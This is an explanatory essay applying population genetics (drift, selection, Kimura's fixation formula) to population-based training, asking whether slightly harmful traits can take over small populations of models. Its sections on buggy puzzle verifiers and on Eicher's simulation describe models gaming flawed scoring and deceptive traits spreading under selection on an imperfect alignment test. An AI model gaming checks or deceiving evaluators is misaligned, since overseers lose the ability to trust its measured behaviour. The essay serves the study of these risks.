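# Drift and selection in population-based training: can slightly harmful traits take over a small population of models?

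## How a population of models is trained, and what drift means

Population-based training trains several neural networks on the same task in parallel, and a program periodically overwrites the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones. DeepMind published the method in 2017, chiefly as a way to find good training settings in one run instead of many. Because the program copies whole models, they resemble a small population of organisms that reproduce by cloning. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how inherited variants spread, has exact results about such populations. One is that a slightly harmful variant can spread by chance to every member of a small population. Geneticists call this kind of random change "drift". Whether drift can also spread a slightly harmful trait through a population of models depends on the details of the copying.

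A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights, usually stored with whatever else the training program needs to resume. Hyperparameters are settings that ordinary training does not change, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The score is the performance measure used to choose which models to copy, and it can differ from the quantity that the training steps improve. For instance, a translation model learns by small adjustments to its weights (gradient steps), but its developers may rank checkpoints by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that gradient steps usually cannot optimize directly.

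### The algorithm

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) set out the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. A population of N models starts with different random weights and different hyperparameters. Each model then goes through the same cycle:

1. **Train.** The model takes a fixed number of gradient steps under its own hyperparameters.
2. **Evaluate.** The program measures the model's score.
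3. **Exploit.** The program compares the score with those of the other members. If the model does badly, the program replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one.
4. **Explore.** After a copy, the program alters the copied hyperparameters a little, typically multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, or draws new ones from the original range. Training then resumes.

When the run ends, the program returns the member with the highest score and the rest have served their purpose.

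One such cycle is a round, which corresponds to a generation. The term is a slight idealisation, because in practice the members are not synchronised. Each writes its latest score and checkpoint to shared storage and reads those of the others when its own turn comes.

Exploring changes only the hyperparameters. The weights are copied unchanged, so the new model starts as an exact clone of the old one. It inherits any habit stored in the weights, whether or not that habit contributed to the high score.

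### Which models copy which

Jaderberg and colleagues used three copying rules. Truncation selection ranks the whole population, and each model in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%. In a binary tournament, each model draws another member at random and copies it if its score is higher, so even a mid-ranked model can lose its weights. The t-test rule also draws a random opponent, but the model copies it only if the opponent's average over its last ten episodes (complete plays of the game) is higher and the difference passes Welch's t-test, a standard check of whether two averages differ by more than chance would readily produce.

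The populations were small, with 10 to 80 members for game-playing agents, 32 in the translation experiment and 45 in an experiment with image generators. Each translation model trained for 400,000 steps with a copying decision every 2,000, or 200 decisions in total. Each image generator also had 200 decisions, one every 5,000 steps over a million steps.

The scores were also noisy. A game-playing agent's score came from its last ten episodes, which can go well by accident. Jaderberg and colleagues consider it a strength of the method that when one agent stumbles on a good strategy, it soon spreads to the others. But under truncation selection or binary tournament, the program also copies agents that scored well by luck without having improved.

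### What the method is used for now

The 2017 experiments mostly concerned games, and the method has only recently been applied to language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained populations of eight language models, and in one case sixteen, by reinforcement learning, in which the models attempt puzzles or office-assistant tasks and an automatic checker rewards success. On a set of logic puzzles with carefully tuned starting settings, the population averaged 77.6% on held-out problems, against 75.4% for eight separate runs using the same amount of computing. From poor starting settings, the population averaged 76.4% and the separate runs 40.9%. The method is therefore most useful when the right settings are not yet known.

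Xu and colleagues made copying harder because their scores are noisy. A model has its weights replaced only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best member by at least 5% of the best score and at least one standard deviation of the population's scores. It then copies a random donor from the top 30%, or an earlier checkpoint that scored as well as the current best. A model with a smaller deficit keeps its weights but gets altered hyperparameters. For the logic puzzles, the score came from 229 problems with two attempts at each. If a model's true success rate is 80%, chance gives its measured score a standard deviation of up to about 1.9 percentage points, while the margin for a copy is at least 4 points when the best score is 80%. This margin blocks many accidental copies but far from all, because models are compared with the best score in the group, which tends to be inflated by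 luck. The run with eight models still had 82 copies, and the run with sixteen had 180.

Population-based training is also currently used in robotics. In *ADEPT*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained sixteen controllers for a robot arm and hand in simulation and compared them every 200 million simulated frames. Each controller in the bottom 40% that was far behind the leader took the weights of a random member of the top 40%. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) still uses the original 20% rule. Eight learners train on simple control tasks, and every ten updates the worst fifth copy the best fifth. Their hyperparameters stay fixed for the whole run, so copying is the only exchange between them.

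### Ten models with meaningless scores

Suppose ten models are trained under the 20% rule, each model's score is a new random number every round, and training between copies changes nothing that matters. Chance alone then determines which two models score lowest and which two score highest in each round, and each of the bottom two copies one of the top two.

Suppose models 3 and 7 come last in the first round, and models 5 and 9 come first. Models 3 and 7 become copies of 5 or 9, so two of the ten original lines are lost. Later losses come more slowly, because a line with three members disappears only after copying has overwritten all three. A lost line can't return, since every new model is a copy of an existing one, so the number of lines falls until all ten models descend from the same original model. This takes about 32 rounds on average, calculated from the probabilities in each round.

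No model in this example was better than another, so each of the ten had a one-in-ten chance of becoming the common ancestor. If only model 4 tended to ramble, one run in ten would end with ten rambling models.

Drift is a change in how common a trait is, caused by chance in which models the program copies. Selection is a change caused by models with the trait being copied more or less often, on average, than models without it. A trait reaches fixation when every model in the population has it. Copying cannot then remove the trait, because there is no model without it left to copy.

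Drift is well known to researchers who study evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that breed candidate solutions to a problem. *Fitness Uniform Optimization* describes it as one of two main causes of lost diversity. The other is selection that favours the best candidates too strongly. Without enough mutation, a population converges on one genome even when there is no selection pressure.

In real runs the scores do carry information, and selection and drift act together. Jaderberg and colleagues drew the full family trees of two of their populations, one of image generators and one of Atari players. In both trees every final model descended from one initial model, although some rival branches lasted a long time. A single common ancestor doesn't show that the best initial model won, because the meaningless scores described above would also have left one.

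### The Wright-Fisher and Moran models

Geneticists work out the consequences of drift in two idealised populations. *Stochastic individual-based models* (Bovier and Kraut, 2026) describes both for a population of fixed size N and a gene that comes in two types. Both have versions for organisms with a single copy of each gene, which fit here because a neural network has one set of weights. Many textbook formulas are for organisms with two copies, such as humans, and have 2N where the formulas for networks have N.

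In the Wright-Fisher model the whole population renews itself at once. Each of the N members of the new generation picks a parent at random from the old one, independently of the others, and takes on its type. Several may pick the same parent, and some members of the old generation leave no offspring. If m members carry a trait now, the probability of n carriers in the next generation is

P(n) = C(N, n) · (m/N)^n · (1 − m/N)^(N − n)

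where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n members out of N. This is the binomial distribution, the same as for the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability m/N. The expected number of carriers stays at m. The variance, N · (m/N) · (1 − m/N), measures the drift in one generation. For a single carrier among ten, the trait disappears in one generation with probability 0.9^10, about 35%. It stays at one carrier with probability 39% and spreads to two or more with probability 26%.

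Drift has no direction, so its name, which suggests one, is slightly unfortunate. Bovier and Kraut remark that it should have been called genetic diffusion.

Selection enters as a bias in the choice of parent. A carrier gets weight 1 + s in the draw and a non-carrier gets weight 1. The number s is the selection coefficient, the relative difference in expected copies, and it is negative for a trait that lowers its carrier's score (a costly trait). The chance that a new member picks a carrier becomes

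p = (1 + s)m / (N + sm)

With ten members, five carriers and a 2% disadvantage (s = −0.02), p = 0.495. The expected number of carriers drops from 5 to 4.95, but chance gives that number a standard deviation of about 1.6, some thirty times the change due to selection. Unlike chance, selection acts in the same direction every generation, so its small effect can accumulate and outweigh chance if it has enough generations. Population size determines how many it has. Bovier and Kraut show that as the population size N grows, chance and selection remain comparable only if s shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If s is larger than that, randomness disappears in the limit and the frequency of the trait follows a smooth, predictable curve.

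The Moran model changes a population of N one member at a time. In each step, one random member produces a copy and one random member dies. The number of carriers, m, can rise or fall by one, each with probability (m/N) · (1 − m/N), or stay the same. N steps count as one generation. Drift per generation is twice as strong as in the Wright-Fisher model, because the variances of the N steps add up to about twice the Wright-Fisher variance.

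Population-based training under the 20% rule falls between the Wright-Fisher and Moran models, since each round overwrites a fifth of the members and keeps the rest. Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models*, analyse roughly this kind of population, in which a fixed fraction changes at each step, and derive the probability and average time of fixation. The fit is imperfect because under the 20% rule only the top fifth can reproduce and only the bottom fifth can die, whereas in those two models any member can do either.

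*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) studies a variant of population-based training in which each member has a set probability per round of being replaced by a copy of a randomly drawn member, with higher-scoring members more likely to be drawn. If that probability is one and all scores are equal, this is exactly the Wright-Fisher model. If the probability is very small, it approaches the Moran model. But the paper's theorems are about the limit of infinitely many members, where drift vanishes, and a population of eight or sixteen language models is far from that limit.

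### The argument in premises

The case for expecting a costly trait to take over a population of models needs four premises:

1. Members of the population differ in some trait that their copies inherit.
2. The trait costs its carriers so little that chance outweighs selection in determining which models the program copies.
3. Copying goes on long enough for one line to take over.
4. Nothing other than selection removes the trait in the meantime.

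If all four hold, the trait can reach fixation even though it lowers the score, but this is not certain. In the ten-model example, the rambling habit does not lower the score, yet nine runs out of ten end without it. Fixation matters in practice because the algorithm returns a single model, which can lack the trait only if some members of the population still lack it.

Members inherit traits almost automatically, because a copy takes over all the weights. It is less certain that members will differ from one another. Xu and colleagues started all their learners from the same pretrained model, so every member had that model's traits before the first copy. Drift played no part in spreading those traits, and the argument applies only to traits that appear later in one or a few members, for example because their random seeds or hyperparameters differ.

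The most difficult part of the argument is the premise about how much the trait lowers a model's score. Rambling lowers scores in the logic-puzzle runs because an answer that hits the length limit scores zero. If the habit spoils one extra answer in 200, it lowers the score by half a percentage point, while luck can shift the score in a single evaluation by up to 1.9 points. The effect of that half point on a model's chances of being copied also depends on the copying rule and on how much the members differ for other reasons.

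Time seems less of an obstacle to takeover. In the ten-model example, takeover needs about 65 copies on average, at two per round, and training the eight language models involved 82. The comparison is rough, because the language models' scores were informative and some of their copies came from old checkpoints.

The basic Wright-Fisher and Moran models don't support the remaining premise, that nothing else removes the trait, because they assume that offspring keep their parent's type. Neural networks, however, keep learning after each copy. In the 2017 experiments, a translation model took 2,000 gradient steps between copying decisions, and those steps could weaken an inherited habit or produce the same habit in a model that had not inherited it.

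## When a trait is harmful: cost to the score and harm to users

Biologists call a mutation slightly harmful if it slightly reduces the number of offspring its carrier leaves. For developers of a language model, harm usually means that the model lies, insults people or writes unsafe code. A trait can be harmful in one sense but not the other, because the program that copies checkpoints acts only on their scores. The theory of drift is about traits that lower their carrier's score, while most worries about trained models are about unwanted traits, which the developers would reject if they knew of them, whatever their effect on the score.

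### Examples from one set of puzzles

Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles that Xu and colleagues used to train language models, contains examples of how what lowers the score and what harms users can agree or conflict. The puzzles come with verifiers, programs that check answers. Xu and colleagues found defects in many of the verifiers and repaired them before the main experiments.

Users don't want a model that rambles past the length limit of 24,576 tokens (word fragments) without reaching an answer. The program also tends to overwrite such a model, because unfinished answers score zero.

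A trait can also be unwanted but neutral, meaning that it doesn't affect the score. The verifier checks only the final answer, so a model that fills its reasoning with insults or false explanations scores the same as a cleaner one if its answers are equally good. Exactly neutral traits may be rarer than they seem, though. Writing twice as much before answering doesn't lower the score directly, but Xu and colleagues compare models after equal running time. The extra text slows training, so a wordy model has had fewer updates by the time it is compared.

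Some unwanted traits raise the score. In two of the arithmetic games, the player must reach a target number using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The original verifier accepted other operators, so a model could win by breaking the rules. In the fifteen-puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, 3,070 of the 6,024 boards were unsolvable because of errors in the generator. A model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the marks for that puzzle.

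The original verifier for magic squares made the opposite mistake. It rejected 48.8% of its own reference answers because they contained negative numbers. A model therefore lost marks for using negative numbers correctly, a skill its developers wanted. A score can penalise a wanted trait even when the scoring program has no bugs. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, by Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues, treats accuracy as a goal that can conflict with fairness and with robustness to deliberately misleading inputs. If robustness reduces accuracy and the score measures only accuracy, selection favours the less robust models.

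An unwanted trait that lowers the score or leaves it unchanged can take over only by drift or by hitchhiking, in which the program copies a model for other reasons and the trait comes with it. If the trait raises the score, selection spreads it directly.

### Why a larger population is no general safeguard

Suppose a quarter of the models start with a trait that raises or lowers their expected number of copies by 5%. The table shows the chance that every model ends up with the trait, calculated with the standard approximation for the Wright-Fisher model.

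| Effect on expected copies | 8 models | 32 models | 80 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% fewer | 18% | 5% | 0.2% |
| none | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5% more | 33% | 57% | 86% |

In a population of eight models, a trait that slightly lowers the score is nearly as likely to take over as a neutral one. With eighty models, it almost never takes over, but a trait that raises the score usually does. A larger population therefore makes a score-lowering trait less likely to spread by chance, but makes a trait that harms users more likely to spread if a flawed score rewards it. Population size doesn't change a neutral trait's chance of taking over if the trait starts in the same share of the models.

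Borghi and colleagues describe the extreme case, a population so large that chance no longer matters. If the weights also adapt much faster than the hyperparameters change, a single equation describes how common each hyperparameter setting becomes. The equation contains only mutation and the average score under each setting, so it accounts for harm to users only if the score measures that harm.

A larger population is thus a reasonable remedy for drift, but a flawed score has to be improved. Dushatskiy and colleagues changed the selection step to consider several objectives at once, and their version did better than the ordinary single-objective method on problems with conflicting goals. Measuring an unwanted trait and including it in the selection would put a previously neutral trait at a disadvantage, but this only works for traits the developers have thought to measure.

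### Settings that raise the score now and lower it later

Selection can also favour a trait that damages the score itself, if the damage comes late enough. The best-known case involves the learning rate. A high rate helps training reach better regions but keeps the weights from settling, so accuracy jumps when the rate is lowered. Good hand-made schedules keep the rate high for much of the run and lower it late.

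Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, found that population-based training often lowers the learning rate far too early. A model whose rate has just dropped outscores its peers at the next comparison, so the program copies it along with its low rate. By the time a high rate would have led to better scores, there may be no models left that have one.

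They measured the damage on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs, using a standard image-recognition network called ResNet-50. Each experiment trained 50 copies. Every 2,400 steps, each network in the bottom quarter copied the weights and learning rate of a random one in the top quarter, then multiplied the rate by 0.5, 0.8, 1.25 or 2. The score was accuracy on 10,000 images held back from training. The best network in each of five experiments reached 75.8% on average. A network trained with a hand-made learning-rate schedule, with only the schedule's overall scale chosen by random search, reached 80.5%.

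Dalibard and Jaderberg then took the learning-rate schedule behind the best score in each experiment and used it to train a new network from scratch. The new networks averaged 71.7% on separate test images, against 76.6% for the hand-made schedule. This shows that the schedules themselves were bad, not just the particular weights that won. The five results had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, so all of them fell well short. A shortfall this consistent points to selection, because drift would have pushed the learning rate up in some runs and down in others.

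FIRE PBT, the proposed remedy, splits the population into groups. One group still chooses which networks to copy by their current accuracy. In the others, a network rates well if its weights improve quickly when trained with the next group's settings, which makes networks that start slowly worth keeping. With 50 networks (four groups of eight, plus 18 helpers that run these tests), the resulting schedules scored 76.5%, about the same as the hand-made one.

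Later experiments found the same greedy selection in simulated robots. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary population-based training with random search, in which 32 agents keep their initial settings and never copy one another. After 50 million steps, population-based training matched or beat random search on four of five tasks. After a billion steps, random search was ahead on four of the five, scoring 7,005 against 3,870 on a walking task. On the hardest task, controlling a simulated human body, one trap was running on one leg. An agent that abandons such a gait scores badly for a while, so the program overwrites it before it can learn a better one.

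Doulazmi and colleagues also ran the method with all hyperparameters fixed, so that the program copied only weights. On some tasks it still did worse than agents that never copied. They attribute this to lost diversity, which seems right, but drift and selection both reduce diversity and the experiment doesn't separate them. Another test, run only on the human-body task with five random seeds, fits selection better. Under the ordinary method, 64 agents did worse than 32, but the larger population should have helped if drift had been the main problem.

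Several newer variants replace random changes to the settings with Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model to predict good settings, but they still greedily favor short-term gains. In *To be greedy, or not to be*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) show that the mathematical guarantees for these variants lead to the results of the greedy schedule, although earlier papers had claimed they lead to those of the optimal one. They conclude that no current variant is best both when short-term gains help in the long run and when they hurt. Results also depend heavily on the number of training steps between comparisons. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) presents an algorithm that restarts with a longer interval whenever progress stalls. On average, it matched or beat five earlier variants over eight tasks.

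Whether a trait lowers the score therefore depends on when the program measures it. The selection coefficient s depends on the score at the moment of copying, so the same low learning rate can have a positive s when the program compares models every million steps and a negative s when it compares them every fifty million.

### A simulation of selection on a flawed test

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated what happens when a test measures the wrong thing. Each "model" in the simulation is a set of beliefs, not a neural network. Each belief has a test signal, which is how good it makes the model look on an alignment test, and a true value, which is its actual effect on the world. In the basic version, both numbers follow a bell curve around zero. Their correlation, ρ, measures the quality of the test. At ρ = 1 the test signal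 predicts the true value exactly, and at ρ = 0 it gives no information about it. A belief is deceptive if its test signal is positive and its true value is negative.

Each test question activates a random tenth of all beliefs, and a model's score F is the average test signal of its activated beliefs. Each member of the next generation then copies model i with probability

p_i = exp(βF_i) / Σ_j exp(βF_j)

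where the sum runs over the whole population. This rule is known as softmax selection, and β sets its strength. At β = 5, a lead of 0.1 in the score brings about 65% more expected copies. According to *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, Eicher's notes on an earlier version, the population had 300 models with 50 beliefs each and ran for 100 generations. Copies were exact in the basic runs.

Eicher ran 50 simulations for each setting. At ρ = 0, deceptive beliefs made up 0.347 of all beliefs at the end, with a standard deviation of 0.052 between runs. The share fell steadily as the test improved and reached zero at ρ = 1. Average true value rose from −0.028 to 0.398 over the same range, while the final test score stayed around 0.4. Selection strength made little difference to the final deceptive share, which varied only from 0.190 to 0.214 between β = 1 and β = 15.

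Eicher names drift as the main cause of change in the runs without mutation. The numbers fit selection better. By Eicher's own formula, the deceptive share starts at

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

which is 0.25 at ρ = 0. Drift has no direction, so it should leave the average over 50 runs near 0.25. The rise to 0.347 comes from selection for a positive test signal, which favours harmful and harmless beliefs alike when the test cannot tell them apart.

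A rough calculation also explains most of the other results. Without mutation, no model can beat the best of the 300 starting models. That model should score about 0.43, and the final scores averaged 0.39 to 0.43. Its expected deceptive share is about 0.33 at ρ = 0 and 0.20 at ρ = 0.5, which the notes list as the value for the runs with varying β. Both shares are close to what Eicher found. In effect, the simulation picks one of the best of 300 random models and fills the population with copies of it. Higher β hardly changes the outcome because it mainly makes this happen sooner.

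Chance shows up in the differences between runs. At ρ = 0, the final true value averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 0.12, so some populations ended with a mostly beneficial set of beliefs and others with a mostly harmful one. Much of this variation is hitchhiking, since each population took on whatever true value its winner happened to have. Drift in the strict sense matters most when selection is weakest. At β = 1, the best starting model gets only about 1.5 copies on average in the first generation and, by the same kind of calculation, disappears by chance in roughly two runs out of five. Losing it barely affects the final score because the runners-up score nearly as well, and Eicher reports only a small dip in final scores at very low β.

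In a second version, the beliefs come from three clusters. Benign beliefs have a high test signal and a high true value, neutral ones are near zero on both, and deceptive ones have a high test signal and a negative true value. The final deceptive share was 0.318 with the deceptive cluster set to 0.1, and 0.553 with it set to 0.5. This share counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, including many from the neutral cluster. In the first case, the settings in the notes imply that it started at about 0.27 to 0.30 rather than 0.1, so selection added only a few hundredths to reach the 0.318 that Eicher calls troubling.

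Mutation adds new variants for selection to act on. When children swapped about 1% of their beliefs for random ones, the final test score at β = 15 rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but average true value stayed slightly below zero. Better testing helped more. Raising the correlation between signal and value during the run cut the deceptive share by 0.044 but also lowered the test score. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and lowered true value. Combining both measures with mutation cut the deceptive share by 0.087 and raised true value by 0.122, with no detectable loss of score.

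The simulation is good evidence that selection on a flawed test can spread harmful traits under simple assumptions. It is much weaker evidence about whether traits that lower a model's score spread by chance, because its population of 300 is far larger than the 8 to 80 models common in practice. Its test also always gives the same model the same score, which removes a major source of drift in real training.

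### Traits that come in degrees

Eicher lists discrete beliefs among the simplifications. Real models are honest to varying degrees, often depending on the prompt, and training keeps changing them. One might therefore object that formulas for genes that are either present or absent don't apply to networks at all.

Even a vague, context-dependent habit is copied whole with the weights, so the part about inheritance is weaker than it sounds, at least at the moment of copying. In the system built by Xu and colleagues, the copy also includes the optimizer state, the running averages that guide the next updates. Hyperparameters are passed on less faithfully. For each one, the overwritten model is equally likely to keep its own value or take the donor's, and the resulting value then has a 20% chance of a random change. One of these hyperparameters is the temperature used in evaluation, which controls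 how random the model's wording is. Two models with identical weights can therefore behave and score a little differently.

Drift can also affect traits that vary by degree, such as honesty. If all ten models descend from one ancestor, they all inherit its degree of honesty, and only later training makes them differ. For these traits, drift appears as a loss of variation and a random movement of the average, rather than as fixation. The formulas for present-or-absent traits can be used once someone chooses a threshold, such as lying in more than 5% of test conversations.

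Geneticists have long had a separate tool for graded traits such as height, the breeder's equation:

R = h² · S

S is the difference between the average of the selected parents and the average of the whole population. R is the resulting change in the next generation, and h² is the fraction of the difference that offspring inherit. When a program copies weights exactly, h² is 1 for anything stored in them.

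*Value dynamics*, a small project on LessWrong, applied this approach to language models. It trained two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, to favor risky gambles or insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. The simplest prediction set h² to 1, so the model's next measured value would equal the average of the kept answers. Over 340 rounds, the average error of this prediction was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change. Predictions of a run's final value using only first-round measurements had an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for predicting no change.

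Chance also mattered, since some runs that differed only in their random seed went up and others went down. Once the simulations included noise from limited sampling, imperfect judging and imperfect training, simulated runs changed direction about as often as real ones (1.22 times per run against 1.20) and ended about as widely scattered.

So graded values still responded to selection and chance in ways that population genetics can describe, even though they were passed on through training instead of exact copying. But the population consisted of answers from one model, not models copying one another, and the loops were short and involved only two kinds of value. The harder part of the objection is that the long stretches of training between copies can change a trait in every member at once.

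## The probability that a costly trait takes over

Suppose for now that training between copies neither creates nor removes a costly trait, so a model has the trait only if it started with it or copied a carrier. Eventually either every model carries the trait or none does, and population genetics has formulas for the chance of each outcome. *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation* (McCandlish and Stoltzfus, 2014) traces their history. J. B. S. Haldane, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright published the first versions between 1927 and 1931. Motoo Kimura generalised them in 1957 and 1962, and in 1959 P. A. P. Moran gave an exact expression for what is now called the Moran model. Early users mostly wanted to know how often a useful mutation must appear before one is likely to take over. They mentioned harmful mutations, if at all, only to note that their chance of taking over was tiny,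 though it need not be in a population of eight or twenty.

### Kimura's derivation

*On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (Kimura, 1962) treats the share of carriers, x, as a continuous variable that changes in many small random steps. The derivation needs only the mean and variance of these steps.

In the Wright-Fisher model, where carriers have weight 1 + s in the draw, the expected share after one generation is (1 + s)x / (1 + sx). For small s, this differs from x by about

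M = s · x(1 − x)

which is the effect of selection. The variance comes from the binomial draw of N new members:

V = x(1 − x) / N

This is the effect of drift. Both are zero when x is 0 or 1.

Now let u(x) be the chance that the trait eventually reaches fixation from a share x. After one generation the share has moved by a small random amount d, and the chance of fixation is u(x + d). Averaged over all the possible moves, that must equal the chance at the start, so u(x) is the average of u(x + d). If the steps are small, u(x + d) is close to u(x) + d · u′(x) + (d²/2) · u″(x), where u′ is the slope of u and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Taking the average and cancelling u(x) leaves

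M · u′(x) + (V/2) · u″(x) = 0

with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Mathematicians call this a backward equation, because its variable is the share at the start and not the share at the end. Kimura first writes a version for the chance of fixation by a given time, and gets this one by letting the time go to infinity.

The solution is short because x(1 − x) appears in both M and V and cancels. Rearranged, the equation becomes u″/u′ = −2M/V = −2Ns, so the slope of u is proportional to e^(−2Nsx). Adding up the slope from 0 to the starting share p, and scaling the result so that u(1) = 1, gives

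u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Kimura's paper has 4Ns where this formula has 2Ns, because N diploid organisms carry 2N copies of each gene. Kimura points out that the general solution also holds for organisms with one copy of each gene and for asexual ones. As s approaches zero, u(p) approaches p, so a neutral trait's chance of fixation equals its starting share.

The formula assumes that nothing else happens to the carriers' line before it takes over or dies out. *From Bad to Good* applies the formula to harmful mutations in simulated populations, mentions this assumption, and treats the results as approximate, partly for this reason.

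### A single carrier

If the trait starts in one model out of N, then p = 1/N and the formula becomes (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

The Moran model has an exact answer, and an easier derivation. Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2026), in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*, start from the fact that the number of carriers, m, is always r = 1 + s times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, whatever m is. It follows that the average of (1/r)^m never changes from one step to the next. *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit* uses the same device, a quantity with a constant average (a martingale), to get fixation probabilities in general. For a single carrier the quantity starts at 1/r. It ends at 1/r^N if the trait takes over and at 1 if the trait disappears, and the average of those two endings must still be 1/r. So

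u = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

The table gives both formulas for a few population sizes.

| Models (N) | s | Neutral trait | Kimura (Wright-Fisher) | Moran, exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −0.02 | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.116 |
| 8 | −0.1 | 0.125 | 0.056 | 0.084 |
| 20 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| 20 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| 80 | −0.02 | 0.0125 | 0.0017 | 0.0051 |
| 200 | −0.02 | 0.005 | 0.000014 | 0.00037 |

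In a population of twenty models, a trait that reduces its carrier's expected copies by 2% takes over about two-thirds as often as a neutral trait. In a population of two hundred, it takes over about 1/365 as often. The Moran values are higher throughout because drift is twice as strong in that model, so selection has less effect.

In a larger population, the chance of fixation also depends much more strongly on the trait's cost. Raising the cost from 2% to 3% lowers the chance by a fifth with twenty models, but divides it by 36 with two hundred. Researchers are unlikely to know a trait's cost to within a percentage point, but with twenty models an error of that size has little effect on the estimated chance of fixation.

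McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin (2013), in *Formal properties of the probability of fixation*, compare a helpful trait with one that is harmful by the same amount. In the Moran model, the helpful trait is e^((N−1)s) times as likely to take over, where N is the population size and s is the difference between the logarithms of the reproductive rates with and without the helpful trait. In the Wright-Fisher model, s is replaced by 2s. With a 2% difference in reproductive rate, the Wright-Fisher ratio is about two for twenty models and nearly 3,000 for two hundred. Even the helpful trait has only a 7% chance of spreading from one model to all twenty, and otherwise it is lost during copying.

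The Moran formula also assumes that the replaced model is chosen at random. Pecho and colleagues studied carriers whose copies always overwrite a non-carrier if one exists. A neutral trait of this kind takes over from a single carrier with probability of about √(2/(πN)). For two hundred models, that is 5.6%, compared with 0.5% under random replacement.

### How good is the approximation for twenty models?

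Kimura's formula only approximates the Wright-Fisher model. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* notes that the formula strictly holds only for large populations and weak selection, and a population of models is not large. An exact calculation uses the transition matrix, which lists the probability of going from any number of carriers to any other number in one generation. *Inference of Selection from Genetic Time Series* gives the entries, which are binomial probabilities like those in the first section, except that selection changes the chance of drawing a carrier.

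With two models, the chance of fixation can be calculated exactly by hand. Suppose one model is a carrier with s = −0.1. Each new member then copies the carrier with probability p = 0.9/1.9. The next generation has two carriers with probability p² and none with probability (1 − p)². Otherwise it still has one, and the process continues. The chance of fixation is therefore p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = 0.4475. Kimura's formula gives 0.4502.

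For twenty models the matrix has 21 rows and 21 columns, but limits on the answer can be found without solving it. In the Wright-Fisher model, no nonzero b keeps the average of e^(bm) exactly constant from one generation to the next for every number of carriers m. But with s = −0.1, the average never rises if b = 0.2071 and never falls if b = 0.2146. Applying the Moran argument with these two values gives an upper and a lower limit, respectively, on the exact answer.

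Calculated this way, the exact probability that a trait takes over a population of twenty models is between 0.0033 and 0.0037 if the trait reduces fitness by 10%. Kimura's formula gives 0.0041. For a 2% reduction, the exact probability is between 0.0331 and 0.0332, and the formula gives 0.0333.

The formula gives a slightly high value each time, which is consistent with a proof by Moran, cited by McCandlish and colleagues, that it is an upper bound on the exact Wright-Fisher value. They also describe a version that replaces s with the difference in log reproductive rates. Numerical tests have found this version about as accurate, and for the 10% disadvantage it gives 0.0035, which is within the limits. Kimura's formula also overestimates the probability for useful traits. For a 10% advantage in a population of 100, it gives 0.1813, while *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical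 Galton-Watson processes* (2026) reports an exact value of 0.1758.

*On the theory of artificial selection in finite populations* (1969) made a similar comparison for breeding, where the breeder keeps the animals with the best measurements. The approximation agreed closely with the exact results except when the population was very small and the gene's effect was large. Populations of models are often very small, so the formula may be inaccurate for traits with large effects. It is accurate enough for slightly harmful traits, which are the ones that can plausibly spread by drift.

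### Nearly neutral traits

If the trait's cost is small, a single carrier's chance of taking over, as a fraction of the neutral chance 1/N, depends only on the population size N multiplied by the cost |s|. That fraction is 90% when the product is 0.1, 58% at 0.5, 31% at 1, 7% at 2, and about one in 2,000 at 5.

Geneticists call a trait nearly neutral if the product of its cost and the population size, N, is below about one. N should be the effective population size, which is the size of an ideal population with the same amount of drift. The limit on the cost is then 1/N, or 12.5% in a population of eight, 5% in a population of twenty and 0.5% in a population of two hundred. The cutoff at one is a convention, and McCandlish and colleagues call any specific cutoff arbitrary because the chance that the trait takes over declines smoothly as the product rises. They cite a 1968 condition of Kimura's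 that amounts to a product well below one and a 1978 condition that amounts to a product below two.

The idea comes from the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution, which Tomoko Ohta proposed in 1973. Kimura's neutral theory held that most changes that accumulate in genes have no effect on survival. If so, they should accumulate at a steady rate per generation, and species with short generations should evolve faster per year. But proteins changed at about the same yearly rate in species with long and short generations. Ohta explained this by proposing that many changes to proteins are slightly harmful. Species with long generations tend to have small populations, where more of these changes are close enough to neutral to spread. These species therefore evolve faster per generation, which roughly offsets having fewer generations per year.

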